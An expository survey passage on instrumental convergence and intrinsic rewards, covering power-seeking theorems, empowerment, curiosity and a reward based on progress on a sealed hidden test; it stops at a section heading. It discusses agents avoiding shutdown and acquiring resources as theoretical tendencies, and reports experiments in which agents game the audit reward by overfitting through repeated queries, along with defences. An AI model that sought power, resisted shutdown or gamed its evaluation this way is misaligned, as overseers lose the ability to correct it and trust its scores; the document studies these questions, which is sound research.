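The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which defines a drive as a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he starts with self-improvement. The robot can change its own software or hardware, and a better search algorithm or a faster way of learning would improve its play in every later game.

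Suppose the robot wins half its games and has time for 1,000 more. A redesign would take as long as 50 games and raise its winning rate to 60%. Its expected wins would be 570 with the redesign and 500 without it. If it had time for only 100 games, the redesign would cut its expected wins from 50 to 30. Self-improvement is therefore a means to most goals that take a long time to pursue, but it is not worth the time for an agent with one short task.

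A careless redesign could also change the robot's goal, which would make every later game worse by the robot's current standards. Omohundro concludes that such a system will study itself closely and write out its goals clearly before it changes anything. It will also remove inconsistencies in its preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles, and a system that can inspect itself has reason to fix such a flaw before anyone exploits it.

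A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), sorts the drives into self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently, and self-improvement. It places exploration under acquiring resources, because a system has to search for resources and gains by reaching them first. The robot would also want to get information through trade, spying or better sensors. This behavior looks like curiosity, but the robot gets no reward for surprise or for learning.

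In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis. He calls a means convergent if it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. The list covers most of what people mean by influence. Knowledge comes under improving one's thinking, since an agent needs information to decide well.

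Bostrom attaches more conditions than Omohundro does. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may have little use for its own knowledge. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Inconsistent beliefs may also take more effort to repair than to keep if nobody is likely to exploit them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests that a machine feels these goals as a person feels urges, which willpower can sometimes resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

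Unlike an intrinsic reward, a means is worth having only while it serves a goal. An agent that wants knowledge for a purpose stops learning when more knowledge would no longer help, whereas an agent with a curiosity reward continues as long as there is something to learn. The difference shrinks when the agent gives up nothing to get more of the means. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to count them again and again, since each count would make it very slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

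### Free information

A theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 supports the claim about knowledge. It shows that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility.

A driver can cross a bridge or go the long way round. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the long way is always worth 5. The driver thinks the bridge has a 40% chance of being open. With no further information, crossing is worth 4 on average, so the driver goes the long way.

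Now the driver can listen to a free traffic report that is right 80% of the time. The driver will hear "open" with probability 0.44, which raises the chance that the bridge is open to 73%, so crossing is worth 7.27. If the driver hears "closed", the chance falls to 14%, and the long way, worth 5, is better. The driver now expects 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5 = 6.

| Report is right | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility |
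|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 5 |
| 60% of the time | 0.03 | 5 |
| 80% of the time | 0.27 | 6 |
| Always | 0.97 | 7 |

The general statement, for a message x and actions a, is

E[max over a of E(u | a, x)] ≥ max over a of E(u | a).

On the left, the agent picks its best action after hearing the message, while on the right it picks one action in advance. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has heard the message can still take the action it would have taken without it.

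The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The information has to be free. A driver should not pay more than 1 unit of utility for the report that is right 80% of the time.
- No one else may react to what the agent knows. A bank clerk who visibly knows the code to the safe is worth threatening, and might prefer not to know it.
- The agent has to update its beliefs as it expects to. If a report is right only 55% of the time and the driver obeys it as if it were always right, the expected utility falls to 4.75.
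- The agent must not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Someone who wants to enjoy a detective novel loses by learning the ending.

Under these conditions, the theorem supports some curiosity, but much less than a reward for information gain would produce. The report that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits of information but no benefit, because it never changes the driver's choice. Broad learning is more attractive for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, because it can't tell in advance which facts will matter. But the theorem leaves out the time the agent spends learning.

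Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects the theorem with control. He measures an agent's power by its set of lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about by some strategy. Without a report, the driver's best strategy always gives 5. With a perfect report, the driver can also choose a strategy that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 5 otherwise. Free information can only add to the set of lotteries, so by this measure it is a form of power.

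### Power as average achievable value

For control, the leading mathematical result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function R, and the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s. Averaging over many reward functions gives

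POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total that grows with the agent's patience into an average per step.

Suppose an agent chooses between switching itself off, which is permanent, and entering a room. From the room it can go to place A or place B and stay there. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If the agent switches off, it gets the off state's reward forever, which averages ½. If it enters the room, it then goes to whichever of A and B has the higher reward, which averages ⅔. With k places to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

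So far, this depends on how the rewards were drawn. A distribution that puts all the reward on the off state would give that state the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result about every reward function together with its rearrangements. In the small example it works like this:

1. Take any three reward values, say 3, 1 and 0, and list the six ways of assigning them to off, A and B.
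2. Find the assignments that favour off. There are two, in which off gets the 3.
3. In each of these, swap the rewards of off and A. The agent now does best by entering the room.
4. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the room as favour off.
5. Count the assignments that the swap did not produce. In two more, B has the 3, and these also favour the room. The final count is four to two.

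The argument works only if the room contains a copy of what the off state offers, plus something extra. Exact copies are rare in larger worlds, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This version compares the sets of states in which an agent could stay or circulate forever. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of endings. If someone kept the game's rules but scrambled its scoring, most of the resulting agents would still avoid the ghosts.

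The definition of POWER does not guarantee that a good plan will seek it. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where going north leaves the agent three final states to choose from, and going north-east leaves two of the same three. When rewards are uniform and independent, the northern state has a POWER of ¾ and the other has ⅔. Yet going north-east is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because it is the shorter route to the two shared final states. POWER is an average across goals, so it can be higher in one state because that state is much better for a few goals, even when most goals are better served by another.

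### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Both quantities score a state by what an agent could do from there. Empowerment counts futures that the agent can reliably tell apart, while POWER measures how well the agent could do at a typical goal. Computing empowerment requires choosing a sensor and a horizon, and computing POWER requires choosing a discount factor and a distribution of goals.

Turner and colleagues show that empowerment can miss control over the path to a final state. In a simple version of their example, an agent goes through one of two black rooms and ends in one of two red rooms. In one building, each black room leads only to the red room on its side. In another, the agent can go from either black room to either red room. In both buildings, the agent can reach either black room in one step and either red room in two, so its empowerment is 1 bit over one step and over two.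 But if there are rewards in the left black room and the right red room, only an agent in the second building can collect both. They note that empowerment could account for this if it measured influence over whole paths instead of single later states.

Noise can make the two measures rank states in opposite orders. Suppose one hall has two doors that always work, each leading to a different room. Another hall has 1,024 buttons, each matched to a different room. A button sends the agent to its matching room one time in five, and otherwise to one of the other 1,023 rooms at random. In both halls, the agent stays in whichever room it reaches.

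| | Two doors | 1,024 buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1.28 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Empowerment favours the buttons because even unreliable control over so many rooms can carry a lot of information. POWER favours the doors because an agent at the buttons gets an average room four times in five, even though the room it wants probably has a reward close to 1. If agents had random goals of this kind, about 64% would choose the doors, so maximising empowerment would lead an agent to the worse choice for most of these goals.

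The result would change if each agent cared about only one of the 1,026 rooms. Nearly all agents would then choose the buttons, since a one-in-five chance is better than none, and POWER would favour the buttons too. Whether empowerment measures a convergent means can therefore depend on what kinds of goals agents have, although the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about those goals.

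### Random goals and their limits

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list. He gives an imaginary agent randomly selected desires and asks which choices become more likely. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its current desires, and give it more choices later. Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count seeking power among the convergent means.

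The bias towards later choices comes from counting plans. If nine out of ten plans begin with picking up a key, an agent with random desires will probably pick up the key, because each plan is equally likely to be its favourite. The bias against chance works in the opposite direction. A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, which is seldom better than the best thing the agent could have had for certain, as in the example of the doors and buttons. Many ways of gaining influence are gambles, and Gallow told critics that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. An agent's first attempts to explore are also gambles, so random desires alone do not determine whether it would rather explore than stay with what it knows.

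Gallow also objects that power can be defined as something useful, in which case its usefulness is no discovery. Tarsney replies by defining power without reference to the agent's own goals and then proving what follows. He imagines an agent whose utility function is generated at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences. The agent chooses between two situations, each with its own set of available lotteries.

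If one set of lotteries contains everything in the other and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set, though the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. The agent is almost certain to choose the larger set if the two sets stand in a stricter relation. Suppose an agent faces equal chances of three outcomes and could gain the ability to move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it likes all three equally, it will want that ability and will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power sometimes work this way.

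Having more options is not enough to make a choice appeal to more agents. Tarsney compares a single lottery with a pair. The single lottery gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. The pair consists of one lottery with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙ and another with ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so in that sense the pair offers strictly more. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the single lottery, and every agent with the opposite preference chooses from the pair. If the two preferences are equally likely, an agent is as likely to choose the single lottery as the pair. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because the only agents that prefer it would have chosen from the pair anyway.

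Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so the possibilities left by one choice rarely include all those left by another. Tarsney proves that no convergent means can rank every pair of situations. He concludes that power does help with most goals, but that this is often not enough to predict what an agent will do. He expects better predictions for agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

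The number of goals that favor an option also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two places, 80% of agents with independent random rewards will choose Dreamland. Thorstad accepts the possible reply that a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, but points out that this reply gives up the method of counting states that made the off state look unattractive. Empowerment has the same problem with the combination lock and its 10,000 settings. In both cases, someone has to decide which differences between states matter for the count to be meaningful.

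### From useful to pursued

In his definition, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it. Thorstad separates the two. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent may likewise reject a means that helps with one goal because it conflicts with another. The argument that such an agent would still seek enough power to endanger people needs further premises about what it values.

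Thorstad also doubts that rearranging goals tells us much about an actual agent. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 3, outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 0. It will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. The number of such rearrangements matters only if training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend their result as a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about the reward function, but add that designers do know something about it because they choose it.

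To illustrate the difference, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused because of the harm. This is evidence that such a model can consider things its instructions leave out. It is weak evidence about what a model would pursue, since Thorstad proposed the plan himself and the model only had to reject it in words. A better test would be to give a model a long task and see whether it gathers money, access or computing power beyond what the task needs.

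The theorem applies to policies that are optimal for a known world, and Turner and colleagues warn that trained agents seldom have such policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result by replacing optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the system from one outcome to another. For example, an agent might pick at random from all the plans that earn at least 1. Averaged over all six ways of assigning the values 3, 1 and 0, it would enter the room two thirds of the time, as often as an optimal agent. The extension does not require perfect planning, but it still relies on counting possible targets, so it leaves open Thorstad's question about which targets training actually produces.

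Self-improvement also raises the question of goal preservation. Omohundro's robot checks each redesign for changes to its goal because it wants its future self to keep playing chess. Gallow's result gives this some support. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, 2025), however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could have good reason to become more capable without being required to keep the goal that gave it that reason.

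### What a convergent self-improvement drive requires

The claim that empowerment and curiosity are convergent self-improvement drives depends on more than influence and knowledge being useful. Capable agents must also seek them for that reason, the formulas for empowerment and curiosity must measure the right kinds of influence and knowledge, and agents that pursue these objectives must get better at tasks they haven't seen before.

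The arguments best support the claim that information and options are useful. Information that might change a decision helps any agent that can use it properly, provided it takes no resources to get, and a strictly larger set of achievable outcomes helps at least as many random goals as it hurts. Neither result shows that an agent will give up resources for information or options, though getting them nearly always requires it. The arguments support the formulas for curiosity and empowerment much less well, because information gain rewards learning facts that no goal needs, raw prediction error rewards noise, and empowerment can favor a thousand unreliable actions over two reliable ones.

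The link to capability is clearest where Turner and colleagues stop assuming that the agent already knows its best policy. They define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent can find for each goal. Their example has five final states, two of which can be reached only through a pair of actions hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of ½. This rises to ¾ once the agent has learned how to reach the three easy states, and to ⅚ once it can reach all five. The environment doesn't change, so the whole increase comes from learning.

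This measure also explains why a novice and an expert should head for different places. A novice benefits more from the part of the world with two easy states than from the part with one easy state and two hidden ones, although the second part offers more to an agent that knows everything. The difference resembles the one between effective and potential empowerment. Zhou and colleagues add that the skills an agent needs may not be tied to one place. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that maximises control over its surroundings might put all its resources into a wooden fortress suited to a forest. If it then has to live in a desert, knowledge of materials and building methods will help it more than the fortress.

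Omohundro's argument and this version of POWER both support the conclusion that an agent that has goals, or might be given one, would benefit from becoming more capable. A designer who wants a self-improvement objective needs the reverse inference, that an agent will become more capable by pursuing empowerment or curiosity. That inference can fail. For example, an agent can raise its empowerment without learning anything by walking to the middle of a room, where it has more places to go.

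## Does a higher score mean a more capable agent?

An agent earns a curiosity reward by learning how the pebbles lie on a beach, and raises its empowerment by walking to the middle of a room. Supporters of the two objectives expect such gains to add up to ability in the long run. A sceptic can reply that neither formula takes into account what the agent will later have to do, so the score could rise for years without the agent getting better at anything people want it to do.

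*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a world in which several objectives fail. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, but its display then stays dark. In play mode, the agent doesn't find this out, but the display keeps working. The agent sets a digit with the machine's buttons, and the machine adds a random colour. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it can't learn anything from using it. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

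An agent that inspects gains strictly more evidence than one that plays. It can reconstruct what it might have observed in play mode by picking random colours itself and copying the alarm's actual behaviour. An agent in play mode can't reconstruct the answer inspection would have given, because an alarm that has been silent for a year may still ring tomorrow. Yet an agent that maximises surprise always chooses to play, whatever its discount factor, because the colours never become predictable. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also chooses to play if it adds up its reward over 64 steps or more. An agent that maximises empowerment makes the same choice, because it has 1 bit of influence over a working display and none over a dark one.

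The proofs concern the best policies for each reward, so the failures don't come from poor learning. But they compare the policies only on evidence. If someone later asks for a particular digit on the display, the agent in play mode can produce it and the inspector can't, while the inspector has the advantage in deciding whether to wait for the alarm. Which of the two is more capable depends on the task, which the rewards don't specify.

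Information gain does better in this comparison. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible worlds and no discounting, an agent with strictly better evidence always has higher total information gain. Under these conditions, the sceptic can object only to what the agent learns about, not how much it learns.

### Progress on a hidden test

Supporters of curiosity can answer part of the objection by choosing carefully where to measure progress. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward an agent for improving its score on a hidden test, which they call a sealed audit. The test is fixed independently of the agent's training, and the agent can't select, change or inspect the examples. It learns only its score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target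 once someone optimises it.

If L(θ) is the average loss, or prediction error, of model θ on the test, the reward for an update is

r_t = L(θ_{t−1}) − L(θ_t).

This is learning progress with two conditions: every update faces the same test, and the agent pays a penalty when its model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the start and 1.4, 1.7 and 0.9 after three updates. The rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.8. They add up to 1.1, which is the first loss minus the last. Over any number of updates T, the losses in between cancel, as the errors did in the derivation of *Curiosity-Critic*:

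r_1 + … + r_T = L(θ_0) − L(θ_T).

An agent therefore can't keep collecting reward unless its performance on the test keeps improving. Randomness can't provide endless reward either. An agent that starts out 90% sure that a fair coin will land heads has an average loss of about 1.74 bits per toss, and no model can get below 1 bit. If the test consists of coin tosses, the agent can earn at most 0.74 bits, however long it studies them.

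A real test has a limited number of examples, so its score differs from the true average loss. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model that the agent could reach. The test might overstate the first loss by Δ and understate the last by Δ, and nothing in between matters, so

total reward ≤ real improvement + 2Δ.

With a Δ of 0.1, the agent in the example might appear to go from 2.1 to 0.8 and earn 1.3 for a real improvement of 1.1. A million further updates would not raise the limit on this excess, provided that Δ covers every model they could produce. For N possible models, n test examples and a loss between 0 and R, a standard result gives

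Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 models, 512 examples, a maximum loss of 4.6 nats and 95% confidence, Δ is at most 0.47, which allows 0.94 nats of unearned reward. Four times as many examples would halve this. The theorem is mostly arithmetic, and Mittal and Gupta checked its core with the proof assistant Lean.

The experiment tested the reward on puzzles in which a model must transform a grid according to a rule. The model could train on 24 families of puzzles with learnable rules and eight of pure noise. In most runs, the same method chose the next family to train on, and only the reward guiding it changed. Each agent had 5,000 training steps, and the next table gives averages over 20 runs.

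| Basis for choosing puzzles | Accuracy on active cells | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which families are learnable | 0.391 | 0% |
| Fall in hidden-test loss | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| None (random choice) | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Raw prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The hidden test gave the best result of any reward, but random choice came close. With this reward, the agent spent almost as much of its training on noise as it did with random choice, so the reward was better at preventing a bad curriculum than at finding a very good one. The final accuracy came from a hidden test on the same kind of puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent got better at other tasks.

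### Earning the reward without improving

Each condition of the theorem matters. If setbacks aren't penalized, the three updates in the example receive a total reward of 1.4 instead of 1.1, and the agent can increase its reward by forgetting and relearning the same thing. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, a model finished 0.07 worse than it began, but a reward that ignored setbacks totaled 1.42.

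An agent that measures progress on examples it has selected itself can score even higher without improving. One such agent earned a total reward of about 29 while its loss on the hidden test fell by about 0.7. When a model trained directly on a test of 24 examples, the reward indicated an improvement of 2.39, but the loss on new examples rose by 1.50. The inequality still holds, but if a model can memorise the test, Δ becomes so large that the inequality rules out almost nothing. This seriously limits its use for large neural networks.

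An agent that can check its score without limit can overfit to the test even if the examples are hidden. It can try small changes to its model and keep those that raise the score, and some of these will fit only chance features of the test examples. In an attack with 8,000 queries on 200 examples, the apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24, while the allowance of 2Δ for the intended models was 1.64. The gap exceeded this allowance in all 20 runs.

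Several defences worked. Scoring each query on a fresh random part of the test reduced the excess to 1.37. Each of three other defences reduced it to zero: rounding the scores, releasing a new score only when it clearly beat the previous best, and releasing only one score. A larger test also helped, as the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more. The drawback is that these defences work by giving the agent less feedback. A single score released at the end can confirm that the agent improved, but it comes too late to guide the training.

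A higher score, even on a perfectly sealed test, guarantees only that the agent has improved on that test. Mittal and Gupta state that their theorem doesn't certify that the test captures everything a deployer cares about, or that the agent is safe. A hidden test on the positions of pebbles would satisfy every condition of the theorem. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) similarly argues that progress is a reasonable measure of interest only for a suitable objective, and that many objectives are too narrow for open-ended learning. An agent may also get better at predicting without getting better at acting, just as a person may learn to predict a grandmaster's moves without learning to win from an unfamiliar position. It can also earn reward by correcting how confident it is, without changing any of its answers.

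The sceptic can accept the whole theorem, because someone has to choose the test, and that choice supplies the information about what matters. The reward also no longer depends only on the agent's own experience, so it is not intrinsic in that sense.

### Empowerment as a radius

Researchers hoped that an agent pursuing empowerment, without being given a task, would still behave in ways that help with many tasks. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al.) proves a limited version of this.

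They begin with a picture of what empowerment measures. From a given state, every policy leads to some probability distribution over later states. Together these distributions form the set of futures the agent can reach. Now pick one distribution q as a centre and find the reachable future p that lies farthest from it, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. The potential empowerment of the state is this largest distance, for the centre that makes it as small as possible:

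E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p of D_KL(p ‖ q).

Capacity is the radius of the set of reachable futures. With the switch that works three times in four, pressing "up" gives the lamp a ¾ chance of being on and a ¼ chance of being off, and pressing "down" gives the reverse. The centre is an even chance of each. Both futures lie 0.19 bits from it, which is the capacity of the switch. A perfect switch has the same centre, but its two futures lie 1 bit away. Noise shortens the radius by bringing the reachable futures closer together.

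A state with high empowerment is therefore central in the sense that it gives access to very different futures, though it needn't be in the physical middle. In one small grid, a key at the end of a hallway opened squares that the agent could not otherwise enter. An agent that sought potential empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the room. In a grid divided by a wall, an agent with a long horizon had the most empowerment in the doorway. With a short horizon, the middle of each half also scored highly, because the agent could make little use of the other half in time.

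The result on later tasks concerns an agent that already has a set of skills. Someone draws a random reward for every later state and tells the agent the rewards, and the agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let J be the average reward it gets this way. The rewards come from independent bell curves with mean zero, so an agent with only one skill has a J of zero. The variance of each reward equals the number of states, which ensures that dividing every state into two equivalent ones doesn't change the result. Under these assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that

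J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80,

where the mutual information between the skill Z and the later state S₊ is in nats.

If an agent has four skills, each of which leads with certainty to a different room, and only the four rooms count as later states, the mutual information is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The formula then guarantees a J of at least 0.69. The true value is 2.06, the average of the highest of four random rewards, so the guarantee is correct but only about a third of the true value. With 100 rooms, the guarantee is 2.28 and the true value is about 25.1, so the guarantee is less than a tenth of the true value.

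The bound holds for any set of skills, including imperfect ones. Learning skills with more distinct results raises the minimum benefit an agent can expect from them on a random task. This supports empowerment as a self-improvement objective, but only in worlds with discrete states and for tasks that favour no state in advance.

### Where the guarantee fails

A higher minimum doesn't imply a higher value. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that has two perfectly reliable options with one that has three unreliable ones. Each unreliable option reaches its own target about 77% of the time and each of the other two targets about 12% of the time.

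| | Two reliable options | Three unreliable options |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Average reward of the best skill, J | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The agent with less influence does better on average, because a choice among three targets is more likely to include a very good one. Part of the difference arises because rewards vary more in the world with three targets. If they varied equally in both worlds, the two reliable options would do slightly better with these particular numbers. But three options that each succeed 80% of the time, and reach each other target 10% of the time, would still earn more reward than the two reliable ones, even though their empowerment is only 0.66 bits. The doors and buttons example above showed the opposite error, since empowerment was higher for a thousand unreliable options than for two reliable ones. A designer therefore can't correct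 the measure just by giving more weight to reliability.

In continuous worlds, the link between empowerment and capability can disappear. A robot arm that can place a cup at any of a million points within a millimetre of a mark on a table has about 20 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre the cup moves, the best and worst of these points differ by at most 0.002 units. Adding more points within the same circle increases empowerment without limit, but the difference in reward still can't exceed 0.002 units.

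*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests fixing a resolution, which has much the same effect as the noise that Jung and colleagues added. At a resolution of one centimetre, all million positions would count as one, and the arm's empowerment there would be zero. This prevents infinite values, but the designer has to decide which differences matter, since a watchmaker needs a finer resolution than a furniture mover.

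The other failure can occur without a continuous space and is closest to the sceptic's original complaint. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 doors, and every future task gives the rooms behind them equal rewards. The agent has 6.64 bits of influence over where it ends up but gains nothing by choosing. Ji and colleagues prove that the mutual information can be arbitrarily large while J is exactly zero, even if the total variance of the rewards stays the same. In the general version of their bound, the guarantee shrinks as the variance of the least variable combination of rewards shrinks. If tasks never depend on some difference between states, the guarantee vanishes, because the agent may have put all its effort into controlling that difference.

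### Mirrors and echoes

An agent may also gain influence over its own input and little else. Abel and colleagues note that the original definition of empowerment concerns the observation that directly follows a sequence of actions. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent in a world of text could satisfy this measure with a command that repeats whatever it types. If it can type any ten letters and see them again, it has 26¹⁰ distinguishable results, or 47 bits, compared with 7.79 bits at the best position next to Klyubin and colleagues' movable box. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world because it lets the agent see every movement it makes.

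The essay's solution is to measure influence on the state of the world instead of on the next observation. This works for the mirror because the position of the agent's body is part of the state whether or not the agent can see it, so standing in front of a mirror adds almost nothing. It doesn't work as well for the echo, because text on a screen is a real change in the world, and controlling it counts fully toward channel capacity even if the rest of the world stays the same. The display in the alarm example was an echo of this kind, and the agent gave up real evidence to keep it.

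*Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021) divides the state into the agent and its surroundings. For a robot, these might be the positions of its gripper and of an object on the table. The reward is the mutual information between the two parts, so the robot earns a reward for pushing the object around but not for waving its gripper in the air. The paper proves that this reward equals the mutual information between the actions and the surroundings if no two actions put the gripper in the same position.

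This removes the mirror's appeal as long as nobody lists the reflection among the surroundings, but someone must again decide which things count as surroundings. The reward is also mutual information, not capacity, so a gripper that merely followed a rolling ball could score highly without influencing the ball.

According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, treating the agent as separate from the world creates another gap between score and capability. A formula that assumes the agent can always send any output doesn't account for someone unplugging the wire that carries it. The agent needs a model of its own actions as physical events, which the formula doesn't provide.

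### Is walking to the middle of the room self-improvement?

Suppose an agent with a sensible horizon, a good sensor and no mirror walks from the corner of a 5 × 5 room to the centre. The average distance to a randomly chosen square falls from four steps to 2.4. The agent will finish its next errand sooner on average, so it has improved its prospects by the measure of adaptation that Ji and colleagues use.

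But the agent has learned nothing on the way. If someone carried it to another room, it would be no better at errands there than before. Even in the same room, the advantage lasts for only one errand, because the agent then starts the next one from wherever the last one ended.

Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment assigns a value to each state and doesn't consider the learning process or the agent's path through the world. They add that an agent that knows little about its environment can be perfectly satisfied if its empowerment is high, so they see empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Belikov points out that a policy can't increase the empowerment of a given state. It can only make fuller use of the influence available there or move the agent to a state with more. An agent motivated by empowerment may stay in a small area that offers many states to switch between.

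Some gains in empowerment don't depend on the agent's position. The agent can carry the key around the grid, and a new sensor or tool would help in many places. A set of skills is even more portable, so the bound on adaptation supports effective empowerment better than it supports walking to the centre. A fair test of self-improvement would return each agent to the same starting point, without anything it had collected, and compare its performance on new tasks before and after training. Learning to open doors might improve performance on this test, but walking to the centre would not.

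### Moving empowerment inside the agent

Zhou and colleagues propose measuring empowerment over something that always stays with the agent, its own knowledge. Their 2025 paper introduced the idea of representational empowerment. The agent keeps a library Z of things it has learned, such as rules, plans or small programs. It can modify the library with a sequence of operations ω, for instance by combining two programs or replacing a specific instruction with a more general one. The library's score is the largest mutual information between the operations and the modified library Z′:

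RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z).

A library scores highly if the agent can turn it into many different libraries and predict the result of each operation. In the proposed design, one part of the agent decides what to keep, using this score as its reward. Another part adapts the library to each new task to earn that task's reward. Organising the library in advance should then save time when a task arrives.

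Zhou and colleagues illustrate the score with an agent that learns to play melodies. One library contains a program for rising notes and another for falling notes. Each program has three variants, but many combinations sound alike, so they estimate six distinct results, or 2.59 bits. If the agent replaces the two programs with a general "move" program that takes a direction, and adds one that repeats a pattern, they estimate 18 distinct results, or 4.17 bits. The more general library therefore scores higher.

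In a third library, a neural network that can generate almost any melody replaces "move". It has 20 settings. Five give predictable results, and each of the other 15 produces one of the same two styles at random. Zhou and colleagues subtract 0.75 bits for this uncertainty and arrive at 3.64 bits, which would make the "move" library better. However, their definition lets the agent choose how often to use each operation. An agent can treat the 15 unreliable settings as one option, so the network gives it six distinguishable choices. Combined with three variants of the repeating program, that makes 18 choices, or 4.17 bits. Both libraries therefore have the same score when it is properly maximised, so the example does not show, as intended, that the score favours the controllable program.

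Measuring empowerment over the agent's own library answers the objection about the centre of the room. An agent can take its library to a new environment, and a more adaptable library is at least a kind of improvement in the agent itself. But the proposal has not been tested with a trained agent, and counting distinct libraries has the same problem as counting distinct states. A library that can be rearranged into 10,000 equally useless forms would score 13.3 bits, the same as the combination lock.

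Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how one measures the difference between two libraries and on which operations the agent has. They suggest judging the difference by what the libraries do when the agent uses them, and letting the agent learn new operations. They also add a program to the library only after it has proved useful in some task. This filter would exclude many useless programs, but it relies on outside tasks.

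Other agents get such information from a language model. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes agents that use a model's judgement in place of a human's to choose which problem to learn to solve next. The agents' designers did not check the model's choices against people's. The paper makes this check for mathematics, comparing a language model's ratings and some simple computable features with mathematicians' selections. It finds that the ratings and features complement each other, so a designer who relied on the language model alone would miss part of what the mathematicians found interesting.

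## What artificial agents learn from these objectives alone

Theory does not settle how much an agent can learn from one of these rewards alone. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test. The researchers trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. In all but the mazes, curiosity was the only reward. They used the game scores only to measure how well each agent played.

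### Playing without a score

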